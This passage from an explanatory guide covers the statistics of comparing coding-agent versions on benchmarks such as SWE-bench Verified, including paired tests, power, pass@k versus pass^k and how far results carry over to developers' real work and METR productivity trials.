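An evaluator needs at least two runs to estimate *w*. If the agent passes a task in *c* of *m* runs, *c*(*m* − *c*) / (*m*(*m* − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). Four passes in five runs give 4 × 1 / (5 × 4) = 0.2.

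For task-sampling error, Miller treats the benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible tasks. Another 500 tasks of the same kind might be slightly easier or harder. If *v* is the variance of *pᵢ* across tasks and the agent attempts each task *R* times, the variance of its score is

(*v* + *w*/*R*) / *N*.

Version A of the running example resolved 60% of 500 tasks in one run, so its total variance per task is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If *w* is 0.08, then *v* is 0.16. The standard error of A's score is √(0.24 / 500), or 2.2 points. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to √(0.16 / 500), or 1.8 points.

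*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit for 16 models on 99 recent LeetCode problems, with five runs per problem and prompt. Unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most, because on about 80% of the problems a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. The models answered in single replies, and agents' longer attempts may vary more.

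The study also shows the effect of a common mistake, treating five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results. The resulting interval is only about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. It is about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about those same 99 problems, because it counts the lasting differences in difficulty between problems as random error.

Published error bars often omit task-sampling error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for basing its intervals only on the variation between runs. Such intervals are right for a claim about the benchmark's 89 tasks, but few readers care only about those tasks.

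### Comparing A and B task by task

Version A resolved 300 of 500 tasks and version B resolved 315, with one run each. Suppose both versions resolved 255 tasks, B alone resolved 60, A alone resolved 45, and neither resolved 140.

Someone who knows only the totals has to treat the scores as independent. The standard errors are √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500) = 2.19 points for A and √(0.63 × 0.37 / 500) = 2.16 points for B. The standard error of the difference is √(2.19² + 2.16²) = 3.08 points. The 95% interval for the difference is 3.0 ± 1.96 × 3.08, or 3.0 ± 6.0 points.

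A paired analysis uses the difference on each task, which is +1 if only B resolved it, −1 if only A did, and 0 otherwise:

- The average difference is (60 − 45) / 500 = 0.03.
- The average squared difference is (60 + 45) / 500 = 0.21.
- The variance is 0.21 − 0.03² = 0.2091.
- The standard error is √(0.2091 / 500) = 0.0204, or 2.04 points.
- The 95% interval is 3.0 ± 4.0 points, or −1.0 to 7.0.

Pairing narrows the interval because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for both versions, and this shared difficulty cancels out. If B had resolved every task that A did plus 15 more, the totals would not change but the interval would be 3.0 ± 1.5. Miller recommends pairing as a free gain in precision, but it requires the result for every task, which vendors often don't publish.

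The type of error bar matters too. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that published error bars often lack a clear label. A bar of one standard error would show B's lead as 3.0 ± 2.0, which looks secure, but a bar that size covers the true value only about 68% of the time.

More runs narrow the paired interval further. If *w* is 0.08 for each version, run-to-run error contributes 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16 to the variance of 0.2091. The remaining 0.0491 comes from tasks on which B's true advantage is larger or smaller than average. With *R* runs per version, the variance of the estimated gap is

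(0.0491 + 0.16/*R*) / 500.

With five runs each, the variance is (0.0491 + 0.032) / 500 = 0.000162, so the standard error is 1.27 points and the 95% interval is about ± 2.5 points. If B still led by 3.0 points after the extra runs, the interval would be 0.5 to 5.5, which excludes zero.

The table shows the margin for other numbers of runs. The last column leaves out the 0.0491, because a claim limited to these 500 tasks has no task-sampling error.

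| Runs per version | Margin for similar new tasks | Margin for these 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 4.0 | ± 3.5 |
| 2 | ± 3.1 | ± 2.5 |
| 5 | ± 2.5 | ± 1.6 |
| 10 | ± 2.2 | ± 1.1 |
| Unlimited | ± 1.9 | 0 |

Unlimited runs would halve the margin of error for the gap between the two models but narrow the interval for A's own score by only 18%. Pairing removes the variation in task difficulty that the models share, so run-to-run error makes up most of the error that remains in the gap. Zhou and colleagues see little value in repeated runs because they look mainly at how precisely each model's own score is known, while Wang strongly recommends them because he looks mainly at the paired difference between two models.

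Wang found this pattern on many benchmarks. One example is a pair of training runs that started from the same model and were tested often on SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the better run led by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved stages of training) raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors. Closely related versions gain most from extra runs because nearly the same tasks are hard for each of them.

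### How many runs to detect a gain

Before testing, an evaluator can work out how many runs a comparison needs to have a good chance of detecting a real gain. This chance is the power of the test, and the usual target is 80%. For a true gap Δ and a standard deviation *σ* between benchmark runs, Bjarnason and colleagues use the formula

runs per version = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / Δ)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With *σ* = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain requires 2 × (2.8 × 1.5 / 2)² = 8.8, or 9 runs per version. Detecting a 1-point gain requires 36 runs per version, which is 36,000 attempts for two versions on 500 tasks.

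Because *σ* measures how much the score varies when the same agent reruns the same 500 tasks, these numbers reflect only run-to-run error. Nine runs can show that B is better on those tasks, but not that it would be better on similar new ones.

In the running example, *σ* is 1.3 points, and three runs of each version are enough to detect a true 3-point gain on the same tasks. For a claim about new tasks, the standard error has to fall to 3 / 2.8 = 1.07 points, which takes 20 runs of each version. A 2-point gain on new tasks would require a standard error of 0.71 points. That would take more than 960 tasks, because no number of runs on 500 tasks can reduce the error that far.

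With one run of each version, a true 3-point gain would be statistically significant only about 31% of the time. An observed lead has to reach 4.0 points to be significant, so every significant lead for B would be larger than the true gain. For the same reason, an impressive result from a small test may be overstated.

### Benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that an average over a large sample of tasks follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this assumption on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 tasks. With 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. The intervals were less reliable with fewer tasks, and also for paired comparisons and clustered data. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling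 the observed results, were also too narrow.

The shortfall is greatest near 0% and 100%. Claude Opus 5 solved 50 of the 51 hard tasks in the revised SWE-Bench Pro. The normal formula gives an interval from 94.2% to 101.8%, but a score above 100% is impossible. If the agent had solved all 51, the interval would have zero width. For the actual result of 50, the Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single score, runs from 89.7% to 99.7%.

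For paired results on a small benchmark, the exact McNemar test is a simple choice. It ignores the tasks on which the versions agree and calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if each remaining task were equally likely to favor either version. If B alone solves 8 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and A alone solves 3, that probability is 23%, while the normal approximation gives 13%. The exact test is conservative. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian paired analysis, which gives narrower intervals but is harder to set up.

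*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies McNemar's test to repeated runs by counting a task as solved only if the agent solves it in every run. This tests whether an agent has become more consistent, which can happen without a change in its average score.

With 500 tasks and 105 disagreements, the normal formula is accurate enough. The correction matters most for Terminal-Bench and for small subsets of larger benchmarks.

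### Tasks from the same repository

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 repositories. If B is better than A at Django, it may score higher on many Django tasks, so those tasks are not independent evidence that B is better in general. For a claim that extends to other repositories, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. Let *Dᵢ* be B's score minus A's on task *i*, and *D̄* the average difference. The evaluator adds up *Dᵢ* − *D̄* within each repository, squares each repository's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of tasks. If B's gains are concentrated in a few repositories, some totals are large and the confidence interval widens.

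The similarity of tasks within a repository can be expressed as an intraclass correlation *ρ*, the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between repositories. With *m* tasks per repository, clustering multiplies the variance of a score by about

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analysed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found a median correlation between tasks from the same repository (*ρ*) of about 0.035. With an average of 42 tasks per repository, even this small correlation multiplies the variance by 2.4 and the standard error by about 1.6. The effect on a paired comparison is probably smaller, because much of the correlation arises from some repositories having harder tasks. When Qiu allowed for difficulty, *ρ* fell to 0.012. If that value applied to the gap between A and B, the margin would grow from ± 4.0 to about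 ± 4.9 points. The true increase may be larger, because the repositories differ greatly in size.

Clustering also matters when choosing a smaller test set. In Qiu's analysis, the standard deviation of a score on 40 randomly chosen tasks was 7.1 points. When all 40 tasks came from two repositories, it was 9.0 points, making the score only about as precise as one from 26 random tasks. Spreading the 40 tasks over eight repositories avoided this loss of precision.

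Clustered methods become unreliable with so few groups. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. A single repository provides no information about how much repositories differ. Qiu suggests estimating *ρ* from earlier submissions instead, and ten of them were enough to predict the spread for a typical new agent.

### Extra comparisons and selected runs

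Extra comparisons raise the risk of a false alarm, as they do with a daily tracker. An evaluator who applies a 5% test to A and B separately in each of the 12 repositories has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so each repository's result would need *p* < 0.0042. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The evaluator can also name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as ideas for later tests.

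Leaderboards make it easy to compare many models at once. In the ranking by Zhou and colleagues, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a score. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of five identical runs will be, on average, about 1.7 points above the true mean, and the best of ten about 2.3 points above it. If the developers of B publish the best of five runs and the developers of A publish their only run, B will appear about 1.7 points better on average even if the two are equal. Reporting the mean of all completed runs avoids this bias.

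Adding runs until the result becomes significant has a similar effect. An evaluator who checks after each of five equal batches and stops at the first *p*-value below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. The evaluator should either fix the number of runs beforehand or use a sequential test, which sets a stricter threshold at each check.

### When the test finds no difference

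The interval from −1.0 to 7.0 in the running example includes zero, but this doesn't show that A and B are equal. B could be anywhere from 1 point worse to 7 points better. A small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two agents, so a vendor could make an update appear harmless by testing very little.

An equivalence test requires evidence for the claim that nothing important changed. Before seeing any results, the evaluator chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The versions count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one to rule out that B is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than that.

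Suppose five runs of each version show B ahead by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 1.27. The 90% interval is 0.5 ± 1.645 × 1.27, or −1.6 to 2.6. The versions are equivalent if the margin is 3 points, because the whole interval falls within it, but the test is inconclusive if the margin is 2 points. It would have been inconclusive at 2 points even if the scores had been identical, because the interval extends 2.1 points to either side. The evaluator would need about 1,700 tasks with five runs each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points when the versions truly are equal.

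A team switching to a cheaper version usually won't mind if the new version is better, so it can run only the test for harm, called a non-inferiority test. Here the lower limit of −1.6 is above −2, so the team could conclude that B is not worse by 2 points or more.

### Passing once or passing every time

Two versions with equal resolve rates can still differ in consistency. Suppose one version always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. If each makes three attempts at every task, the consistent version still solves half the tasks. The other solves 87.5% of them at least once, but only 12.5% all three times.

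Two metrics capture this difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. For a task that the agent solved in *c* of *n* runs, the estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The evaluator averages the results over all tasks.

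If an agent succeeds in three of five runs on a task and *k* = 2, there are 10 possible pairs of runs. One pair contains only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Three pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.3. Putting the observed success rate of 0.6 into the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)² gives 0.84 for pass@2 instead of 0.9. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. The size of the error depends on the number of runs, so the shortcut can also bias a comparison between versions with different numbers of runs.

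Pass@k suits a workflow that can make several attempts and recognise a good one, for example by running reliable tests the team already has. Without such a check, pass@k overstates what users will get, because it counts a task as solved if any attempt passes the benchmark's hidden tests, which users don't have. *τ-bench* (2024), a customer service benchmark, introduced pass^k for work in which the agent has to succeed every time. Pass^k also suits coding agents that work unattended, such as one that updates dependencies every night.

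Pass@5 and pass^5 can differ widely. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in the simpler harness was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. An upgraded model that tries more varied approaches could therefore raise pass@5 while lowering pass^5, and pass@1 might not change.

### Dividing a fixed budget

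A team should attempt every suitable task once before repeating any. A new task reduces both the error from sampling tasks and the error from run-to-run variation, while another run on an old task reduces only the second. Suppose a team can run 500 attempts per version. With the variances from the running example, one run on each of 500 tasks gives a margin of ± 4.0 points, and five runs on each of 100 tasks give ± 5.6.

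A small subset of a benchmark can also have too few tasks to show which agent is better. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) uses public results to repeat comparisons between agents on only a share of each benchmark's tasks. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough to meet the paper's targets for errors and unresolved comparisons, while SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left more than a quarter of the comparisons unresolved.

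The calculation changes if the team has to build new tasks, which takes far more work than running an agent. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per task:

*R* = √((*w* / *v*) × (cost of one task / cost of one run)).

For a single model's score on the LeetCode problems, *w*/*v* was 0.28. If a new problem costs as much as four runs, *R* is √(0.28 × 4) = 1.1, so one run per problem is best. In a paired comparison, the corresponding ratio is 0.16 / 0.0491 = 3.3, and the cost of one run covers an attempt by each version. If a new problem again costs four times as much as a run, *R* is √(3.3 × 4) = 3.6, so about four runs of each version per problem are best.

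Repeating only some tasks can also narrow the interval around a model's score. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan for five runs on each of 880 coding tasks when the budget covers only 1,100 runs. Its design runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the second runs mostly agree with the first, the missing runs would probably have agreed too, so the interval can be narrower. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, this design gave narrower intervals than 1,100 runs chosen at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. These intervals describe one model's score on a fixed set of tasks, so they don't cover new tasks or the difference between two versions.

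Evaluators can also run tasks with less predictable outcomes more often. The classical rule, Neyman allocation, makes each task's number of runs proportional to √(*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)). Suppose 300 of the 500 tasks always have the same outcome and the other 200 each have a variance of 0.2, which again gives an average variance of 0.08. Running the 300 stable tasks once each and the other 200 eleven times each takes 2,500 runs, the same as running every task five times, but reduces run-to-run error by about a third.

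However, the evaluator doesn't know in advance which tasks are stable, and *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) notes that finding out uses part of the same budget. The two versions may also be unpredictable on different tasks. For a single comparison, running every task the same number of times is simpler and nearly as good. A team that tests a new version every week can use its old results to decide how many runs each task gets.

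### DeltaSelect and the price of a cheap test

A developer who changes an agent's instructions several times a day can't rerun 500 tasks after every edit. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) proposes a much smaller test for A/B comparisons between the current agent and one changed version. The method uses published results from DeepSWE, in which each of 113 tasks was run four times with each of 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort.

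DeltaSelect scores an attempt by the share of fail-to-pass tests it passes, so partial progress counts. For each task, it draws one of the four runs at random for every combination and calculates how closely these results correlate with the combinations' scores on the whole benchmark. After 10,000 draws, it ranks the tasks by the fifth percentile of the correlation, which favours tasks informative even in an unlucky draw. Only 22 of the 113 tasks reached 0.50 on this measure. The method then goes down the ranking and picks every task that fits the remaining budget. A separate regression for each task converts its result to the scale of the full benchmark, and the final score is a weighted average of the converted results.

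In one example, Claude Opus 5 at medium effort led Gemini 3.6 Flash at high effort by 20.3 points on the full benchmark. Conn projects that one run of each agent on nine selected tasks would detect this gap for $113, while the published runs cost $3,064. But 20 points is a very large gap, and the projection relies on the same data used to select the tasks. Conn also didn't compare the selected tasks with random ones at the same cost, so it isn't clear how much of the saving comes from the selection.

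In a case study of a realistic job, Conn revised a set of instructions for GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, testing ten configurations on the same eight tasks. The 13 evaluations cost $27.86 in total. The cost of one evaluation fell from $4.18 with the first instructions to $1.75 with the last, and every task became cheaper (*p* = 0.008). The score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but the change was not significant (*p* = 0.326), and Conn correctly says that it establishes neither a gain nor equivalence. The standard error of the change was 5.9 points, so its 95% interval runs from about −6 to 18 points. A test this small can reliably detect only true changes of about 17 points or more.

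The standard error is uncertain because Conn ran the final configuration only once and borrowed the variances from published runs in another harness. Published scores transferred poorly between the two harnesses. The same model scored 21 points higher in Codex than the published results predicted at low effort, and 26 points higher at medium effort. Conn therefore requires a new baseline in the harness the developer uses.

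Selecting tasks this way also makes the results less general, because the selected tasks are those that best tracked the differences among past models, and a new version may improve in a way that they don't capture. Instructions revised repeatedly on the same eight tasks can also end up suiting those tasks and little else. DeltaSelect is useful for catching a large loss or a clear change in cost during development. Before a release, the developer still needs to compare the old and new versions on a larger set of tasks not used in the revisions.

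## From benchmark tasks to other projects, users and dates

An evaluator who has ruled out chance, leaks and faulty tests can say that version B is better than version A on one set of tasks. Whether B is also better at a particular team's work is a question of external validity. Scores seldom carry over to other tasks, because those tasks are easier or harder. But a team choosing between the versions only needs the difference in scores to carry over, or at least its sign.

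### How the task mix can change the winner

In the running example, A resolved 300 of 500 tasks and B resolved 315. Suppose the benchmark contains bug fixes, new features and migrations, which move code to another language, library or platform:

| | Tasks | A resolved | B resolved | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 350 | 217 (62%) | 238 (68%) | +6 |
| New features | 100 | 57 (57%) | 56 (56%) | −1 |
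| Migrations | 50 | 26 (52%) | 21 (42%) | −10 |
| All | 500 | 300 (60%) | 315 (63%) | +3 |

A team can estimate the gap for its own work by multiplying each kind's gap by that kind's share of the work and adding the results. If the team's work is 30% bug fixes, 40% new features and 30% migrations, the gap is

0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × (−10) = −1.6 points.

A is now the better choice, even though there were no new agent runs. If new features stay at 40% of the work, A leads whenever migrations make up more than 20% of the work.

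The new estimate is less precise because 50 migrations now carry 30% of the weight. If outcomes vary equally in all three kinds of task, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.8 points, as if the benchmark had only 273 tasks. The 95% interval is −1.6 ± 5.4 points, so the team no longer has a reason to prefer B, though it has no strong reason to prefer A either.

Reweighting also assumes that the benchmark's migrations resemble the team's. If they don't, the gap within that row can change too.

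### Six differences between a benchmark and a team's work

- The language and repository. SWE-bench Verified covers 12 Python projects. By contrast, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) draws 100 tasks from 87 projects in 11 languages, and 38 of the 69 tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026) use C or C++, compared with three in Python. B's lead will shrink elsewhere if its extra training was mostly on popular Python code. It can grow on unfamiliar code if A's score depended on knowing famous projects.
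- The kind of task. A lead in fixing bugs may reverse in migrations, as in the example, or in reviewing code, which few benchmarks test.
- The length of the work. Suppose a job has eight steps that must all succeed, and A succeeds at 90% of steps and B at 93%. A finishes 43% of the jobs and B finishes 56%, so a 3-point lead becomes 13 points. It shrinks or reverses if B's early code is harder to build on.
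- The manner of interaction. B gains if it keeps track of requirements that arrive one at a time, and loses if it ignores corrections or follows mistaken ones.
- The user. An expert who catches most bad patches benefits less from a version that writes fewer of them. Short, casual requests, like those in RealSWE, favour a version that guesses missing details well. The organisation matters too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 firms and found that agents raised coding productivity, but that slower code review kept part of the gain from reaching software output. If reviewers are already the bottleneck, a version that writes code faster may deliver little more.
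- The date. Vendors update both products, and people change what they give to agents, so a gap measured in spring may be gone by autumn.

### What developers asked for in 4,782 sessions

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) measured two of these differences, the kind of task and how users interact with the agent. They analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an agent in JetBrains code editors. An open-weight model sorted about 14,000 user messages into 16 kinds, such as bug fix, planning and code review.

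Bug fixes and new features make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but only 44.8% of the messages in these sessions. Users also asked how their own code worked (6.1%) and asked general programming questions (9.7%). The shares are approximate, because three classifier models agreed on only 76.1% of labels and the researchers had no human labels to check them against. Errors of that size are very unlikely to explain the gap between 45% and 94%.

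About half of the sessions (50.9%) contained a single message, so the usual benchmark format of one request per task is fairly realistic for them. The study concentrates on the 33% with at least three messages. In these sessions, users often switched between kinds of work, such as from a feature request to a question about existing behaviour and then to a review. Their opening messages averaged about 31 words, and later ones averaged 16 to 19.

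Slinko and colleagues tested whether this changes an agent's results by splitting the issue text of each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages. The agent received the messages in order within one conversation and had to act on each before seeing the next. The repositories and final tests stayed the same. Four models each attempted every task in mini-SWE-agent, three times with the whole text and three times with the split text.

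Splitting the request roughly doubled the cost. Resolve rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between identical runs. The paper reports no significance tests, but if outcomes vary as much as in the running example, three runs on 700 tasks would give a margin of error of about ±1.7 points for each model on these tasks. A large effect on the resolve rate is therefore unlikely, at least for these four models.

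The added cost can still change which version is cheaper. Suppose version A's cost per task rises from $1.00 to $2.40 when requests arrive in stages, and version B's rises from $1.20 to $1.80. A benchmark with complete requests would show A as cheaper, even though a team that works in stages would pay less for B.

### User edits during a repair

The split messages in that pilot were fixed in advance, but real users react to the agent and sometimes change the code themselves. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that users changed the repository in 59.0% of sessions in public data from SWE-chat. Its framework, SWE-Touch, tests how agents cope when such a change is wrong.

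For each task in SWE-Touch, a separate agent writes a small, plausible edit near the code that needs repair. The edits average seven lines on SWE-bench Verified. The software then checks that the edit alone doesn't solve the task, that the reference solution does, and that the two together fail. When the agent under test reaches the affected code, SWE-Touch applies the edit and sends a message from the simulated user. It can do this up to three times per attempt.

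Nine models each attempted 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, three times alone and three times with these edits. The average resolve rate fell by 7.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 lost less than 2 points and kept the top two places, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Two successive MiniMax versions changed places:

| | Working alone | With user edits |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% |
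| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Gap (M2.7 − M2.5) | +0.8 | −3.5 |

The gap changed by 4.3 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 points estimated from the spread of the runs, so chance could explain this reversal. The differences between models with small losses and those with large losses are much less likely to be due to chance.

Seven models' scores fell by an average of only 0.1 points when the simulated user's edit agreed with the task, so interruption alone doesn't explain the losses. In 63.3% of the failures that Tan and colleagues audited, the agent had left the user's mistaken code active.

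These figures come from a stress test. Most real edits are probably not designed to conflict with the task, and few users would reapply a mistake twice. If *q* is the share of tasks with such a conflict, the estimated lead of M2.7 over M2.5 is 0.8 − 4.3*q* points, which is zero when *q* is about 19%. A team would need to know how often its own developers make conflicting edits before using this result to choose a version.

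### Building on the agent's own code

Most benchmarks discard an agent's code after grading it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes the agent keep working on its code, through a total of 196 stages across 36 problems. In one problem, the agent writes a search tool for Python files, then adds support for two more languages, search by code structure, automatic repairs and finally three further languages. An agent that builds Python's rules into every function will have to rewrite much of its code.

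At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation. A stage counts as solved only if the code passes all the tests for that stage and the earlier ones. GPT 5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of the stages (29 of 196), and no model completed a whole problem.

The results for successive Claude Opus versions depend heavily on what counts as success:

| | Core tests of the current stage | All tests, old and new |
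|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 9.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 67.3% | 9.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 65.8% | 8.2% |

Opus 4.6 scores almost 10 points higher than Opus 4.5 on behaviour that the current requirements state explicitly, but leads by only one stage when everything has to work. Orlanski and colleagues report each model's best run, which favours any model with more runs. They also use each vendor's own harness, so the harness may have changed along with the model.

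They also measure erosion, the extent to which complexity is concentrated in a few functions. Each function has a mass equal to its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function with complexity 16 and 100 lines, which has a mass of 160, and ten functions with complexity 4 and 16 lines each, which have a combined mass of 160. Its erosion is 50%.

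Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts. Between versions, average erosion fell for OpenAI's models, from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, but rose for Anthropic's, from 0.70 with Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. A team that maintains its code for years might care more about erosion than about a difference of a few percentage points in resolve rate.

It is less clear whether erosion caused later failures. The cost of a stage more than doubled between the beginning and end of a problem, and the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%, but later stages may also be harder. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the same agent a clean and an eroded program with identical behaviour and asking it to add the same extension to each.

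The agents' code was also twice as eroded as that of 473 human-written Python repositories. That comparison is rough because the agents were writing small new programs, while the repositories include large, mature projects. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT 5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it solved also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

### Developer trials and the effect of newer tools

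A randomised trial with working developers comes closer to everyday use than any benchmark. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. It randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

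METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the data had become unreliable. For the ten developers who returned from the original trial, AI now appeared to shorten tasks by 18%, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

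The participants and their tasks had changed along with the tools. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant finished none of the tasks he or she was assigned to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while waiting for an agent, which made their hours hard to count.

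A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will show a saving of about 7%. METR therefore considers its new estimates a probable lower bound, but warns that they are only very weak evidence of the improvement's size.

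*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reweights the results towards the missing tasks and developers to try to correct for this. The overall estimate rises from a 6% speed-up to about 20%, but only under deliberately high assumptions. Reweighting shows how much the estimate could depend on the mix of tasks and developers, but it can't recover results for tasks that nobody submitted.

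METR has since compared two versions directly in a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and everyone spent eight hours making the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the researchers choose the task, participants cannot hold back work, and because everyone has AI, fewer people have a reason to refuse to take part. But a single optimisation task is weak evidence about bug fixes or migrations, so the design improves internal validity while reducing external validity.

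The 2025 result remains evidence about those developers and the tools of early 2025. It does not establish the effect of AI on programmers today. Published findings should therefore include the versions tested and the months of testing, so that readers can tell when the findings no longer apply.

### Why newer models are harder to measure

Evaluations without human participants also become outdated. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon at about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, had often guessed how long people would need for them, and was running out of tasks that the model failed.

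METR then added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows more than fourfold in eight months, the time between the end of METR's first developer trial and its report on the second.

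Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, so human performance is becoming a less useful baseline. Work without a checkable answer is even harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A new version's lead on checkable tasks therefore may not extend to work that depends on judgement.

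These problems affect comparisons between versions less than they affect absolute figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor cancels out when an evaluator divides one horizon by another. The error wouldn't cancel if METR had tested stronger people on the harder tasks, a possibility ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

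Some data from everyday work suggest that benchmarks overstate the time horizons of agents doing such work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's plot with internal figures from two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios mean little because they reflect both real overestimation and differences in how each party defines and times a task.

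### Can any benchmark represent real use?

Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) argues that a team can't tell from public benchmarks which model suits it. The benchmarks omit the team's private libraries, conventions, instruction files and tools, and vendors train their models to do well on the benchmarks. According to the article, if a benchmark didn't test a team's use case, "the score carries no information about it".

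That goes too far. The article recommends benchmarks for ruling out weak models and noticing when a new version is much worse, and they couldn't serve either purpose if their scores carried no information about other work. The article's main recommendation, to run both models on the team's own tasks, is sound, but it suggests five to ten tasks are enough to start. With ten tasks and the variation in the running example, the 95% margin for the gap is about ±28 points. Such a test can expose a broken tool or a doubled cost, but it can't show which of two similar versions is better.

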